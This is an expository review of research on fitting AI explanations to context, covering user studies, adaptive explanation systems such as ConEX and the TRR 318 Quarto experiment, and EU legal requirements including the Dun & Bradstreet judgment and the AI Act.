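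The new version removed several remaining simplifications. Half of the transactions in the original were fraudulent, while the new version used the true rate of 15%. Analysts could now pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they do at work, instead of having to approve or decline it. The main measure changed from accuracy to the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimate that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer about $300, including long-term effects, while declining a genuine one costs about $80.

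The analysts judged 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. The methods TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME produce feature attributions. Two of the conditions were controls with fake explanations, which highlighted either random features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of an internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost (%) | Seconds per decision | Accuracy (%) | Passed to a senior colleague (%) |
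|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 5.9 |
| Data and risk score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 2.2 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 3.2 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 2.8 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 2.6 |
| With random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 1.2 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 1.6 |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but it didn't significantly reduce the revenue lost. They declined fewer genuine orders but still let through about as much fraud as before, which is the more expensive mistake. Adding explanations to the score improved none of these outcomes. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by about 16 and 14 seconds per decision.

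The analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. They were less confident with the fake explanations and rated the information in them much lower. So unlike the participants in *Beyond Satisfaction*, these professionals could recognise an empty explanation, but they didn't notice that the real ones weren't helping either.

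The first experiment's choice of measure can't be the whole reason the second reached a different conclusion, because explanations didn't improve accuracy in the second one either. The fraud rate, the option to pass on a case and the number of transactions also changed, and nobody knows which of these changes mattered. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the fake ones last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by the end the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. The analysts said they missed the feedback they get at work, so even this experiment differed from the job in a way that may matter.

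The experiment shows that a realistic study can still produce misleading results about the setting it imitates. It involved three analysts at one retailer, so it can't show that attributions are useless for detecting fraud in general.

In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) see the same pattern across the field: some studies report that explanations help, while others report no effect or harm. Even simple models confuse people. In one case, people who saw a diagram of a decision tree assumed that the feature at the top was the most important. Sokol and Vogt believe a main reason for the inconsistent findings is that researchers rarely consider context when they choose what to measure and how.

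Some of the inconsistency may come from how researchers describe their results. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues list studies of medical diagnosis in which detailed explanations increased trust, and another in which they led to overreliance. If the explanations simply made people more willing to follow the AI, "trust" and "overreliance" could be a favorable and an unfavorable name for the same effect.

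Sokol and Vogt propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately, as software engineers do with programs. Researchers could check by computation whether a counterfactual is correct, and use studies with people only to learn how a particular audience uses it in a particular setting. This would narrow the problem, because a proof that a method is faithful to a model still holds when the audience changes. They also suggest that a new method for producing counterfactuals would need no user study at all, since researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people. That is hard to reconcile with their own warning that such results often don't carry over. In Wang and Yin's study, for example, counterfactuals gave participants little help in deciding when to trust a model.

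In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) use the term "portability trap" for the habit of reusing a method wherever it will run, even though a tool designed for one social setting can mislead or do harm in another. They trace the habit to programmers learning to value code that works anywhere. Machine learning strengthens it by grouping problems by type of calculation. Predicting who will reoffend and predicting who will default on a loan are both "classification", so the same code can do both.

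Attribution methods are portable in this way. SHAP, which produced the attributions for the refused loan, also appeared in 17 of the 82 healthcare studies, and the fraud analysts saw a version of it. The arithmetic is equally valid in all these settings, but we can't infer from this whether the attributions will help a doctor, a fraud analyst or an applicant.

Selbst and colleagues add that a tool may fail to transfer even within one field, since two courts can have different concerns about fairness. Similarly, if one bank lets its loan officers overrule the score and another doesn't, the same attributions could change a decision at the first bank but only help the officer explain it at the second.

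### Could a few factors be enough?

A more optimistic view is that most of the 600 situations differ in ways that hardly matter. If expertise and verifiability (whether people can use the explanation to check the advice) account for most of the variation in an explanation's effect, a designer could measure those two factors and ignore the rest, without needing a study of 120,000 participants.

Some evidence supports this. Fok and Weld's comparison suggests that verifiability separates the successes from the failures fairly well. In Vaccaro and colleagues' latest analysis, the strongest predictor of how much AI helped people was whether the AI or the person was better at the task alone. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested different formats in a task where an algorithm suggests which settings to try next. People reported less mental effort and better performance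 with explanations than without, whatever the format. If format made no difference, researchers would have one fewer factor to consider, but these results are people's own ratings, which are poor evidence of whether an explanation helped.

The optimists also have a good reply to the argument from numbers, which is that one well-chosen factor can capture an interaction between other factors. Suppose people's skill and the AI's skill each have five levels, which makes 25 combinations. If only the difference between the two matters, there are nine cases, from −4 to +4. Verifiability may work similarly, because it depends on the person, the task and the explanation together. Interactions would then be common, but one number could summarise many of them.

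The amount of new information in an explanation may be another factor of this kind. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests that researchers could first watch people make decisions without explanations, find out what information they miss, and choose an explanation that supplies it. This sets a limit on how much an explanation could help, but it can't show whether people will use the information or trust the AI too much once they have it.

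Expertise is a weaker candidate for predicting an explanation's effect. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 25 healthcare studies whose participants differed in experience, but only nine analysed what difference experience made, and their results conflict. In one, senior physicians performed better than junior ones, while another found no significant difference. In a third, experienced participants gained the most from explanations and the least experienced lost the most. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* looked at experience with AI instead, and found that written explanations led people without AI experience to unwarranted trust as often as warranted trust. People with AI experience who received written explanations had the best results.

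The conflict may arise because "expertise" covers several different skills, or because the benefit of an explanation doesn't steadily rise or fall with expertise. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* suggests that highly skilled users may find an explanation obvious while unskilled ones can't follow it. If so, explanations would mainly help people with intermediate skill. Expertise would then appear to increase the benefit in a study of beginners and intermediates, but reduce it in a study of intermediates and experts.

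A few factors can likely predict a good deal about whether people will follow advice correctly, but these are probably relations such as "better than the AI" or "able to check this", not fixed traits of a person. How much they predict is still unknown, and Vaccaro and colleagues don't report how much of the variation the characteristics they studied explain together.

An experiment could settle this without testing all 600 situations. Researchers would pick 60 at random. In each, 50 people would get the AI's advice alone and another 50 would get the same advice with an explanation. That takes 6,000 people, a twentieth of the full number, although each person would have to make many decisions to keep the margin of error small. Before the results came in, independent judges would rate how easily people could check the advice, and the researchers would test each participant's skill at the task.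 The researchers would then fit a model with only those factors to 40 of the situations and use it to predict the results in the other 20.

The model would be worth using only if it did better than the simple guess that an explanation has the same effect everywhere. If it predicted the new situations about as well as repeating the same experiments would, further factors could add little, and the optimists would be right. If it did no better than the simple guess, designers would have to keep testing each setting separately. Some of the situations should include feedback and run for several weeks, because a model that worked only for beginners would not account for how people change. Berger and colleagues call for a systematic exploration of this kind, and for researchers to share their data on individual decisions so that others can study learning.

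Even a clear success might not apply to the loan applicant, because most of the evidence for these factors comes from people who were deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice. The bank has already made its decision, so she has no advice to accept or reject.

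## How can a system fit its explanations to the situation?

A bank has to explain its refusals now, even if no one ever runs an experiment large enough to predict which explanations will help. Researchers have tried three ways of fitting an explanation to the person and the circumstances. A program can select or edit explanations using stored information, a language model can write a new explanation for each reader, or a system can work out what to explain during a conversation.

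### Editing an explanation with stored facts

*ConEX* (Khaled and Ehab, 2024) starts from Dey's definition of context and divides it into static and dynamic parts. The static part covers facts about the subject, such as a film's genres and actors, and about the system, such as what a five-star rating means. The dynamic part covers who the user is, what they want and believe, what they did before, and their current situation, including their mood and the people with them.

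ConEX adapts explanations without changing the AI model. An ordinary explanation method first produces feature attributions. A component called the mediator then looks up the stored context, and another called the adaptor edits the attributions to fit the facts about the subject and the user.

Khaled and Ehab built a version for film recommendations. In their example, the system recommends *Lethal Weapon 4*, and the attribution method gives its highest number, 0.737, to film noir, although the film doesn't belong to that genre. The method's top genre was missing from the film in 88.4% of cases. The adaptor therefore removes every genre that the film doesn't have or that has a negative attribution. It then adds the share of the user's top-rated films that belong to each remaining genre.

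| Genre of the film | Attribution | Share of the user's top-rated films | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.322 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Action | 0.312 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Drama | 0.062 | Not a listed preference | Removed |
| Crime | −0.382 | Not needed | Removed |

The simplest version of the explanation gives comedy as the reason for the recommendation. The personalised version gives action instead, and adds that half of the films the user rated highly were action films. In a third version, a text generator writes the explanation from the genre, an actor and the user's situation. For a user who was sad and with a partner, it described watching the film as "the perfect way to shake off the blues".

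Khaled and Ehab argue that replacing comedy with action isn't misleading, because action also had a positive attribution. But the total mixes what the attribution method found with what the user tends to like. Crime had the largest attribution of the film's four genres, positive or negative, yet it doesn't appear in the final explanation. The original attributions were also poor, since the simplified model that produced them recovered only 42.9% of the recommender's choices, and the user can't tell this from the final sentence about action.

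If none of the film's genres has a positive attribution, the system drops the recommendation. That may be acceptable for films, but a bank can't withdraw a refusal because its explanation method failed.

In a survey, 136 people compared the three versions for three films. The simplest was the least popular on all six questions. The personalised one came first for honesty, transparency and overall trustworthiness, and the generated paragraph came first for knowledge of films, reflecting the reader's interests and helping to choose the next film. The survey didn't test whether any version helped people choose films they enjoyed. The ratings data also didn't include people's moods or who they were with, so Khaled and Ehab assigned these at random. The value of fitting an explanation to someone's real situation therefore remains unknown.

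### Choosing an explanation by argument

*Clash of the Explainers* (Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou, 2023) proposes a system that chooses between explanation methods. The system stores a model of the stakeholder, facts about the AI system, and arguments for and against each method. A component called the reasoner determines which arguments survive.

The reasoner accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if the reasoner has already rejected everything that does. It rejects any argument attacked by one it has accepted. One argument can therefore defend another by defeating its attacker. Designers can also rank the arguments, so that a weaker one can't defeat a stronger one.

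Suppose the bank can offer either the counterfactual or the attributions and writes down five arguments. The last three columns of the table show how the reasoner would treat the arguments for the applicant under each type of model and for an auditor who suspects discrimination.

| Argument | What it attacks | Applicant, linear formula | Applicant, random forest | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the counterfactual, because it gives a target | Using the attributions | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
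| Use the attributions, because they cover every input | Using the counterfactual | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| This reader may mistake attributions for advice | Using the attributions | Accepted | Accepted | Doesn't apply |
| The boundary between approval and refusal may be jagged | Using the counterfactual | Doesn't apply | Accepted | Doesn't apply |
| One refusal can't reveal a pattern | Using either | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Accepted |

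With the linear formula, no argument attacks the argument that the applicant may mistake attributions for advice, so that argument defeats the case for attributions. The case for attributions was the only argument against the counterfactual, so the system gives the applicant the counterfactual.

If the bank switches to a random forest, neither explanation remains acceptable. Methnani and colleagues propose a default explanation for cases where the reasoner finds no acceptable position, because they think some explanation is better than none. That seems wrong here, because an applicant who spends two years working towards a target that turns out to be useless would have been better off with no explanation.

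The reasoner also rules out both explanations for the auditor. The bank could add another candidate, such as a comparison of men's and women's scores across all its files. But the reasoner can only choose from the explanations the bank has listed, and a bank with something to hide might leave that comparison out.

The main advantage of this approach is that people can check the arguments. In Methnani and colleagues' example, an estate agency must explain a disappointing valuation to a house seller. They conclude that the agency should use a counterfactual explanation, such as that the house would have been valued at the expected price if it had an extra balcony. They reject LIME, an attribution method, because someone could manipulate it to hide bias.

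However, their printed rules seem to lead to the opposite choice. The only rule against using a method applies to methods that need a lot of computation, and their list of facts says that counterfactuals need a lot and LIME needs little. No listed fact establishes that counterfactuals are trustworthy enough to justify the extra computation. A reader can find this problem by reading a dozen or so lines, but finding it would be much harder if the system had learned how to select methods from data.

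Methnani and colleagues had not yet tested the system with people, and they assumed its model of the stakeholder was accurate. They recognised that reading an explanation changes what someone knows, so the system would have to keep updating this model, but they left the method to later work.

Both this system and ConEX are based on the representational view of context, since their designers decide in advance what kinds of facts to store. ConEX can record that a user's mood has changed, but it can't detect when something outside its categories starts to matter.

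### Having a language model write the explanation

*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a software package that sends SHAP attributions to one of OpenAI's GPT models and returns an explanation in ordinary language. Developers can supply descriptions and clearer names for the inputs, along with background on the purpose of the model being explained. They can also choose the explanation's language and whether it is for a general reader or an expert. The package puts all this into a prompt with the attributions and a chart.

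It also adds some fixed instructions, partly because ChatGPT sometimes confused the chart symbols for the average prediction and the prediction being explained. In the loan case these are 48 and 35, so if ChatGPT swapped them, the applicant would read that she had scored enough to get the loan.

Dwiyanti and colleagues tried the package on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests and demographic data. Five laypeople and two doctors rated three kinds of explanation from 1 to 5 for how understandable they were.

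| | SHAP chart only | Chart with generic text | Chart with contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

Adding any text raised the laypeople's rating by 1.09 points, and adding context raised it by another 0.64. The doctors saw little difference between the two texts and preferred concise explanations. The study had only seven participants, so the exact numbers mean little. Nobody tested whether the participants had understood the explanations correctly.

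One of the generated texts described a patient's high level of a liver enzyme as "possibly due to alcohol use". The remark is medically sensible, but alcohol use wasn't an input to the model being explained. The patient could easily conclude that the AI system had classified her as a heavy drinker. A language model draws on what it has learned about livers as well as the attributions in the prompt, and the reader can't tell which source a statement comes from. Asking for more background and relevance probably encourages such additions.

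Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, want explanations to draw on outside knowledge. They propose "Explanatory AI", which aims to show users why a recommendation makes sense in their work, whereas conventional explainable AI mostly aims to show how a model reached its output. They suggest that many organisations will need both.

One study combined research on human explanation with interviews of six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts, and derived ten design principles. These include letting users ask follow-up questions, adapting to their skill and language, and revealing details gradually. The interviews gave some support for adapting to the situation as well as the person. Nursing staff tolerated longer explanations on quiet evening shifts but wanted only "the bottom line" when busy.

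Meske and colleagues drew mock-up screens but did not build or test a system, and they say they have no evidence yet that their design improves understanding or decisions.

A system that explains why a decision makes sense treats the decision as sound. If the bank has recorded the applicant's debt ratio wrongly, a language model could write a convincing paragraph about why lenders worry about debt, but she needs to see the incorrect figure.

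To guard against this problem, Meske and colleagues require an explanation to be not only plausible but also faithful to the model or sources it describes, factually true, consistent with professional knowledge, and useful for a responsible decision. They allow a system to leave out details but never to give a reason that its sources don't support. A letter that mentioned only the applicant's debts could meet these requirements, but one claiming that people with three years in their job often miss payments would not, because the formula contains no such finding.

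This distinction is useful, but leaving things out can also do harm. The loan officer who truthfully named income as the largest factor could have persuaded the applicant to change jobs, which would have lowered her score. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that simplifying an explanation for novices may remove qualifications, and that novices are the readers least able to notice the omission. They leave it to domain experts and the organisation using the system to decide which factors an explanation must always mention.

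They recommend withholding an explanation or marking it as unverified if the system can't verify it, and asking a person to check it when the stakes are high. This is safer than Methnani and colleagues' default explanation, at least when people might act on what they read.

ContextualSHAP also takes the representational view, because a developer describes the reader beforehand and the reader can't reply. Explanatory AI mixes the two views, since it would store users' characteristics but also let a conversation change what it explains.

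### Explaining as a joint process

Researchers at TRR 318, a German research centre run by the universities of Bielefeld and Paderborn, want people to help decide what a system explains to them and how, which they call co-construction. According to the centre's glossary, *Sprache für die Beschreibung von Erklärprozessen*, co-construction depends on monitoring (checking whether the other person is following as expected) and scaffolding (adjusting the amount of help accordingly). The explainer also keeps a partner model, a set of assumptions about the explainee's knowledge, role and characteristics.

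For example, the loan applicant might begin a call by asking what a debt ratio is. The officer defines it, and the applicant realises that the bank has the wrong figure for hers. The officer corrects it, but her score is still too low, so she asks what would be enough next year. Within a few minutes she has needed a definition, a recorded figure and a target. A profile written before the call would probably not have predicted this sequence.

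TRR 318 reports from its 2021 to 2025 research that needs can change like this within a single interaction. People also want different kinds of understanding. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, or knowing that something is the case, from enabledness, or knowing how to do something. Either can be shallow or deep. The applicant may only want to know how to qualify for the loan, while the developer needs a deep comprehension of the model. Comprehension and enabledness often depend on each other, since it is hard to do something complicated without understanding it.

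### Adaptive and fixed explanations compared

A TRR 318 experiment, *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026), tested whether adapting during an explanation helps. A program explained the board game Quarto to 199 people, divided equally between three versions.

The fixed version gave each piece of information once, and participants couldn't respond. In both adaptive versions, they could click a happy or unhappy face, or type a question. One adaptive version used these responses only to estimate which facts each person had understood. The other also estimated the person's expertise, mental workload, attentiveness and cooperativeness, each as low, medium or high.

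The program estimated people's workload by comparing their typing speed and how much they deleted with their own averages. It then chose the next fact and how to present it. For example, it might compare Quarto with chess for someone who seemed to know board games, and give a plain statement to someone who didn't. If a person didn't seem to have understood something, the program could rephrase it or add an example.

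| | Fixed | Adapts to knowledge | Adapts to knowledge and the four other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 80 | 147 | 146 |
| General understanding compared with the fixed version | | No significant difference (p = .194) | Higher (p = .028) |
| Deep understanding compared with the fixed version | | No significant difference (p = .238) | Higher (p = .036) |

Only the fully adaptive version significantly outperformed the fixed one. The test statistics imply a difference of slightly under half a standard deviation on both measures, which would be useful in practice.

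However, the adaptive explanations took nearly twice as many turns, and people who received the fixed one couldn't ask questions or have anything repeated. Some or all of the improvement may have come from this extra help rather than from the program's judgments about people. A fairer comparison would use a fixed explanation of the same length that also let people ask questions. The two adaptive versions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that estimating the four characteristics was worthwhile.

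The paper also summarises a 2023 experiment that compared continuous adaptation with adaptation that stayed fixed during the explanation. Both improved general understanding compared with a non-adaptive version, but only continuous adaptation significantly improved deep understanding.

People in the 2026 experiment felt more in control with the adaptive versions, but they found the fixed explanation more consistent and no less satisfying. They also rated it as better structured than the fully adaptive one. Sometimes the program recognised a question but estimated that the person lacked the necessary background, so it explained something else first without telling them why. Science of Intelligence's *Consistent guidance, happier learners* describes an experiment in which 120 people learned vocabulary with a robot, and suggests that predictability may matter more than personal adaptation.

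A language model might be able to adapt without these special mechanisms. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) analysed conversations between Llama 3.1 and 277 people about Quarto, black holes or sleep. Some people used a version given a short prompt to explain, while the others used one whose prompt also described monitoring and scaffolding.

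The longer prompt made the model test people's knowledge more often and write shorter replies. People sent it more messages, an average of 9.3 compared with 8.2. But the model still tended to give monologues, and it was inconsistent in adjusting to what people understood. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so these results may underestimate what current models can do.

### Context as part of the conversation

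TRR 318 is now studying context itself. Bielefeld University's *Renewal of TRR 318* (2025) reports about 14 million euros in new funding for three and a half years from January 2026. The researchers will examine how professional roles, tasks, norms and earlier interactions affect explanations. They want systems to work out with users which of these factors matter, so that system and user construct the context together.

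This approach is the closest of the three to the interactional view. In *Exploration of Explaining Content*, Främling, Wrede and Thommes (2026) argue that systems need to deal with factors outside their predefined scope and may have to create new concepts for particular explainees. They also want consecutive explanations to remain coherent, which could help with the inconsistency that people noticed in the Quarto experiment.

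The Quarto program still falls short of this goal. It constantly updates its estimates of the same four characteristics, but it can't add a fifth. If someone mentioned that she was learning the game to teach it to her six-year-old, the program would have nowhere to record this, although the information should change which rules and examples it chooses. In this respect the program's design follows the representational view, even though its designers think of explaining as a joint process. A language model could respond to such a remark at once, but it has no explicit model of her that anyone could inspect.

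### Objections to tailoring

To tailor an explanation, a system has to know something about the person, and collecting that information reduces their privacy. The film system used people's age, gender, occupation and viewing history, and is also designed to use their mood and who they are with. The Quarto program analysed typing and deletions, which people may not realise they are revealing. If a bank inferred from these signals that an applicant was confused or anxious, it could use the information for purposes other than explaining, such as selling her a more expensive loan.

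A system can ask people what they need. The Quarto researchers want future versions to ask directly about expertise and workload. A bank could ask whether the applicant wants to contest the decision or apply again, and delete her answer afterwards. Asking wouldn't reveal needs she isn't aware of, but it would avoid a good deal of surveillance whose benefits are still uncertain.

Manipulation is harder to prevent. Methnani and colleagues warn that people can "weaponise" explanations, for instance by making others overconfident in an AI system. Tailoring makes this easier because it reveals what a particular person finds convincing. Suppose a bank discovers that rejected applicants rarely appeal when the letter begins with their income. It could begin every letter that way, and requiring faithfulness would not stop it, because the comparison with the average applicant is faithful.

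Methnani and colleagues propose keeping a record of why the system selected each explanation. An auditor could then find a rule that favoured explanations leading to fewer appeals. This works only if the record contains the bank's real reasons, and a language model that writes each letter afresh may not follow any written rule. Letting the applicant ask for a different comparison would give her some protection even if no auditor checked the record, although she would have to know what to ask for.

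Another objection to tailoring is that it gives people different accounts of the same decision. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* warns that choices about explanation can leave some people less able to understand a system than others and can obscure who is accountable for it. If the bank gives the auditor a full table and the applicant one sentence about her debts, she may never learn that her time in the job counted against her. Two refused applicants who compared their letters might also suspect that the bank was making up its reasons.

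But different accounts needn't contradict each other. The attributions and the counterfactual answer different questions, but both follow from the same formula and recorded figures. Meske and colleagues similarly describe a loan officer who uses a technical report for compliance and a narrative to explain the decision to the applicant. The bank could store one complete record of each decision, check every explanation against it, and let the applicant see whatever the auditor sees.

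Giving everyone the same explanation wouldn't produce equal understanding either. In Dwiyanti and colleagues' small study, the doctors found the plain SHAP chart much easier to understand than the laypeople did. A bank that sent every applicant that kind of chart would mainly help those who already knew how to read one.

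## How does the law require explanations that fit the situation?

Lawmakers have the same problem as the bank, on a larger scale. They want people to receive useful explanations but can't list every kind of decision, model and reader in advance. European lawmakers have mostly responded by stating what an explanation must achieve and leaving the details to companies, regulators and courts.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, lets people who are subject to certain automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what this phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union.

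### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain its assessment, and the firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it hadn't already told her.

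It had given her only a score and a statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

An Austrian court ruled against the firm in October 2019. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, Vienna's city council decided that the firm had done enough, although it had told her nothing more since then. CK challenged the council in another court, which asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert listed four items:

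- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

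### What counts as meaningful

The Court of Justice first considered the word "meaningful", which some language versions of the GDPR express as useful and others as relevant, important or intelligible. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then looked at the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. It concluded that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form.

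This formula covers several things that researchers usually study separately. "Actually applied" requires faithfulness, so a description of equal weighting would not explain a refusal that came from another calculation. Whether an explanation is intelligible depends on the reader. The Court also named contesting a decision as the main task, and Liao and colleagues' six usage contexts do not include it.

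A company can't meet the requirement just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, but it can't refuse to explain a system because it is complex. A bank that uses a random forest therefore has to explain its decision, and sending the applicant hundreds of decision trees wouldn't be enough. It is less clear whether the bank in the loan example could just send its three-input formula, which isn't complex but which many applicants couldn't use.

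The Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. She could obtain the recorded data itself under another part of the same right. Together, the explanation and the data would let the loan applicant find the error in her recorded debt ratio and see that correcting it wouldn't be enough. Neither would help her argue that the bank shouldn't count years in the current job at all.

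If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides case by case how much the person can see. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the judgment a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest decisions. The Court strengthened their right to an understandable explanation but excluded detailed technical information and added a burdensome procedure for trade secrets. This criticism is partly convincing. CK had good reason to doubt what the firm told her, and in the expert's view she needed the formula and a list of scores to check it. She might also have had help from a lawyer or statistician who could understand much more than she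 could. The judgment doesn't stop a company from providing the formula along with a plain explanation, but few companies are likely to volunteer the formula.

### Two duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It has separate rules for two audiences. Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it, called the deployer, to interpret its output and use it properly. Under Article 86, the deployer must give people affected by certain decisions "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers by Agent Liability EU, says the provider's instructions should contain what the deployer needs to write its explanation.

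A person has a right to an explanation under Article 86 only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty to explain therefore depends partly on how she sees her own situation.

Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by an Austrian ministry, that lawmakers deliberately made Article 86 broader than the GDPR's rule on decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 86 can also apply when a loan officer makes the decision but relies mainly on a credit score. The difference has been smaller since the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender's choice depends heavily on it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't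 already provide the same right.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 13 is one of the postponed provisions. The amendment doesn't mention Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026.

It is doubtful, though, whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have also been postponed. For most high-risk systems in use before the new dates, the amended Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would let a bank keep its present scoring model beyond December 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

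The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive currently matters more for loans. It has applied since 20 November 2026, according to the blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026). It gives consumers a right to an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, which makes the GDPR an important guide to what the explanation should contain.

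| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it must cover | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Person subject to a solely automated decision | Procedure and principles actually applied | 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing | Logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
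| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but possibly without effect so far |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation using a high-risk system | What it needs to interpret and use the output | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The GDPR could also change, because a separate proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

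### What legal experts think of the usual explanations

None of these rules specifies an explanation method. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether common explanation methods would satisfy the GDPR. They contacted about 30 specialists in law and AI, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

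The experts imagined advising a bank that used a random forest to decide on loans. They saw explanations of two refusals, one of a high-risk customer and one of a customer the model had wrongly classified as high-risk. Every expert saw a SHAP chart of how the model worked in general, along with two of three types of explanation of the individual decision: SHAP attributions, counterfactual examples, or a pair of rules giving the reason for the refusal and a way to reverse it.

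The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The general SHAP chart did worst, because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. A small majority of those who saw the counterfactuals thought they would help a customer contest the decision, which somewhat supports the Court's suggestion. But they considered the counterfactuals inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought customers would like seeing how to improve their chances, but found the counterfactuals no help in assessing the risk of discrimination.

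Some experts wanted a justification as well as an explanation. An explanation describes how the model reached its result, while a justification gives reasons the bank was entitled to decide that way. For example, the −4 for years in the job explains part of the applicant's low score. To justify the −4, the bank would have to show that counting time in the current job is legitimate, even if it disadvantages women who took time out to raise children.

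Based on the interviews, State and colleagues distinguish an explanation's context from its audience, meaning whoever receives it. Context includes the sector, the country, and the legal framework and how it applies to the decision. Suppose the refused applicant moves from Vienna to Chicago and a lender there refuses her too. The audience is the same, but the legal requirements are different. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the United States has no general right to an explanation, but lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit.

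The distinction between law and audience is useful because a bank can look up a country's law but not what an applicant will understand. But the two overlap. State and colleagues describe them as closely connected, and the GDPR makes the audience part of the legal requirement by requiring information to be intelligible. The ICO simply counts audience as one of its five contextual factors.

Most of the experts thought the amount of information shouldn't depend on whether the decision was favourable, although one said that people would be less demanding after an approval. In the interviews, one expert expected more significant decisions to need more detail. The study shows how some lawyers reason about explanations, but it had too few participants to show what most lawyers think. The experts were also guessing what an average customer would understand, and no customers took part.

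### Open standards and checklists

"Meaningful information" is an open standard that sets a goal and leaves companies to work out how to reach it. The expert's four items in CK's case are closer to a checklist. The open standard adapts more easily because it covers a three-input formula, a random forest and models that didn't exist when lawmakers wrote it. But a company may not know whether it has complied until a court decides.

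*Going beyond computer says no* (2026), an article in the *Tilburg Law Review*, notes that the Court left open what should count as meaningful, and proposes concrete guidelines based on ideas from computer science and American standards agencies. Such guidelines could help companies, because even lawyers' summaries can mislead them. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) says that companies must provide detailed information on "the data and formulas". A company that followed this advice by sending CK only her data and a complex formula would fail the Court's test.

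Vagueness also harms the people the law is supposed to protect. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice, and her case then had to go back to Vienna. If the law had contained the expert's list, the city council could have seen at once that the formula and the values for each factor were missing.

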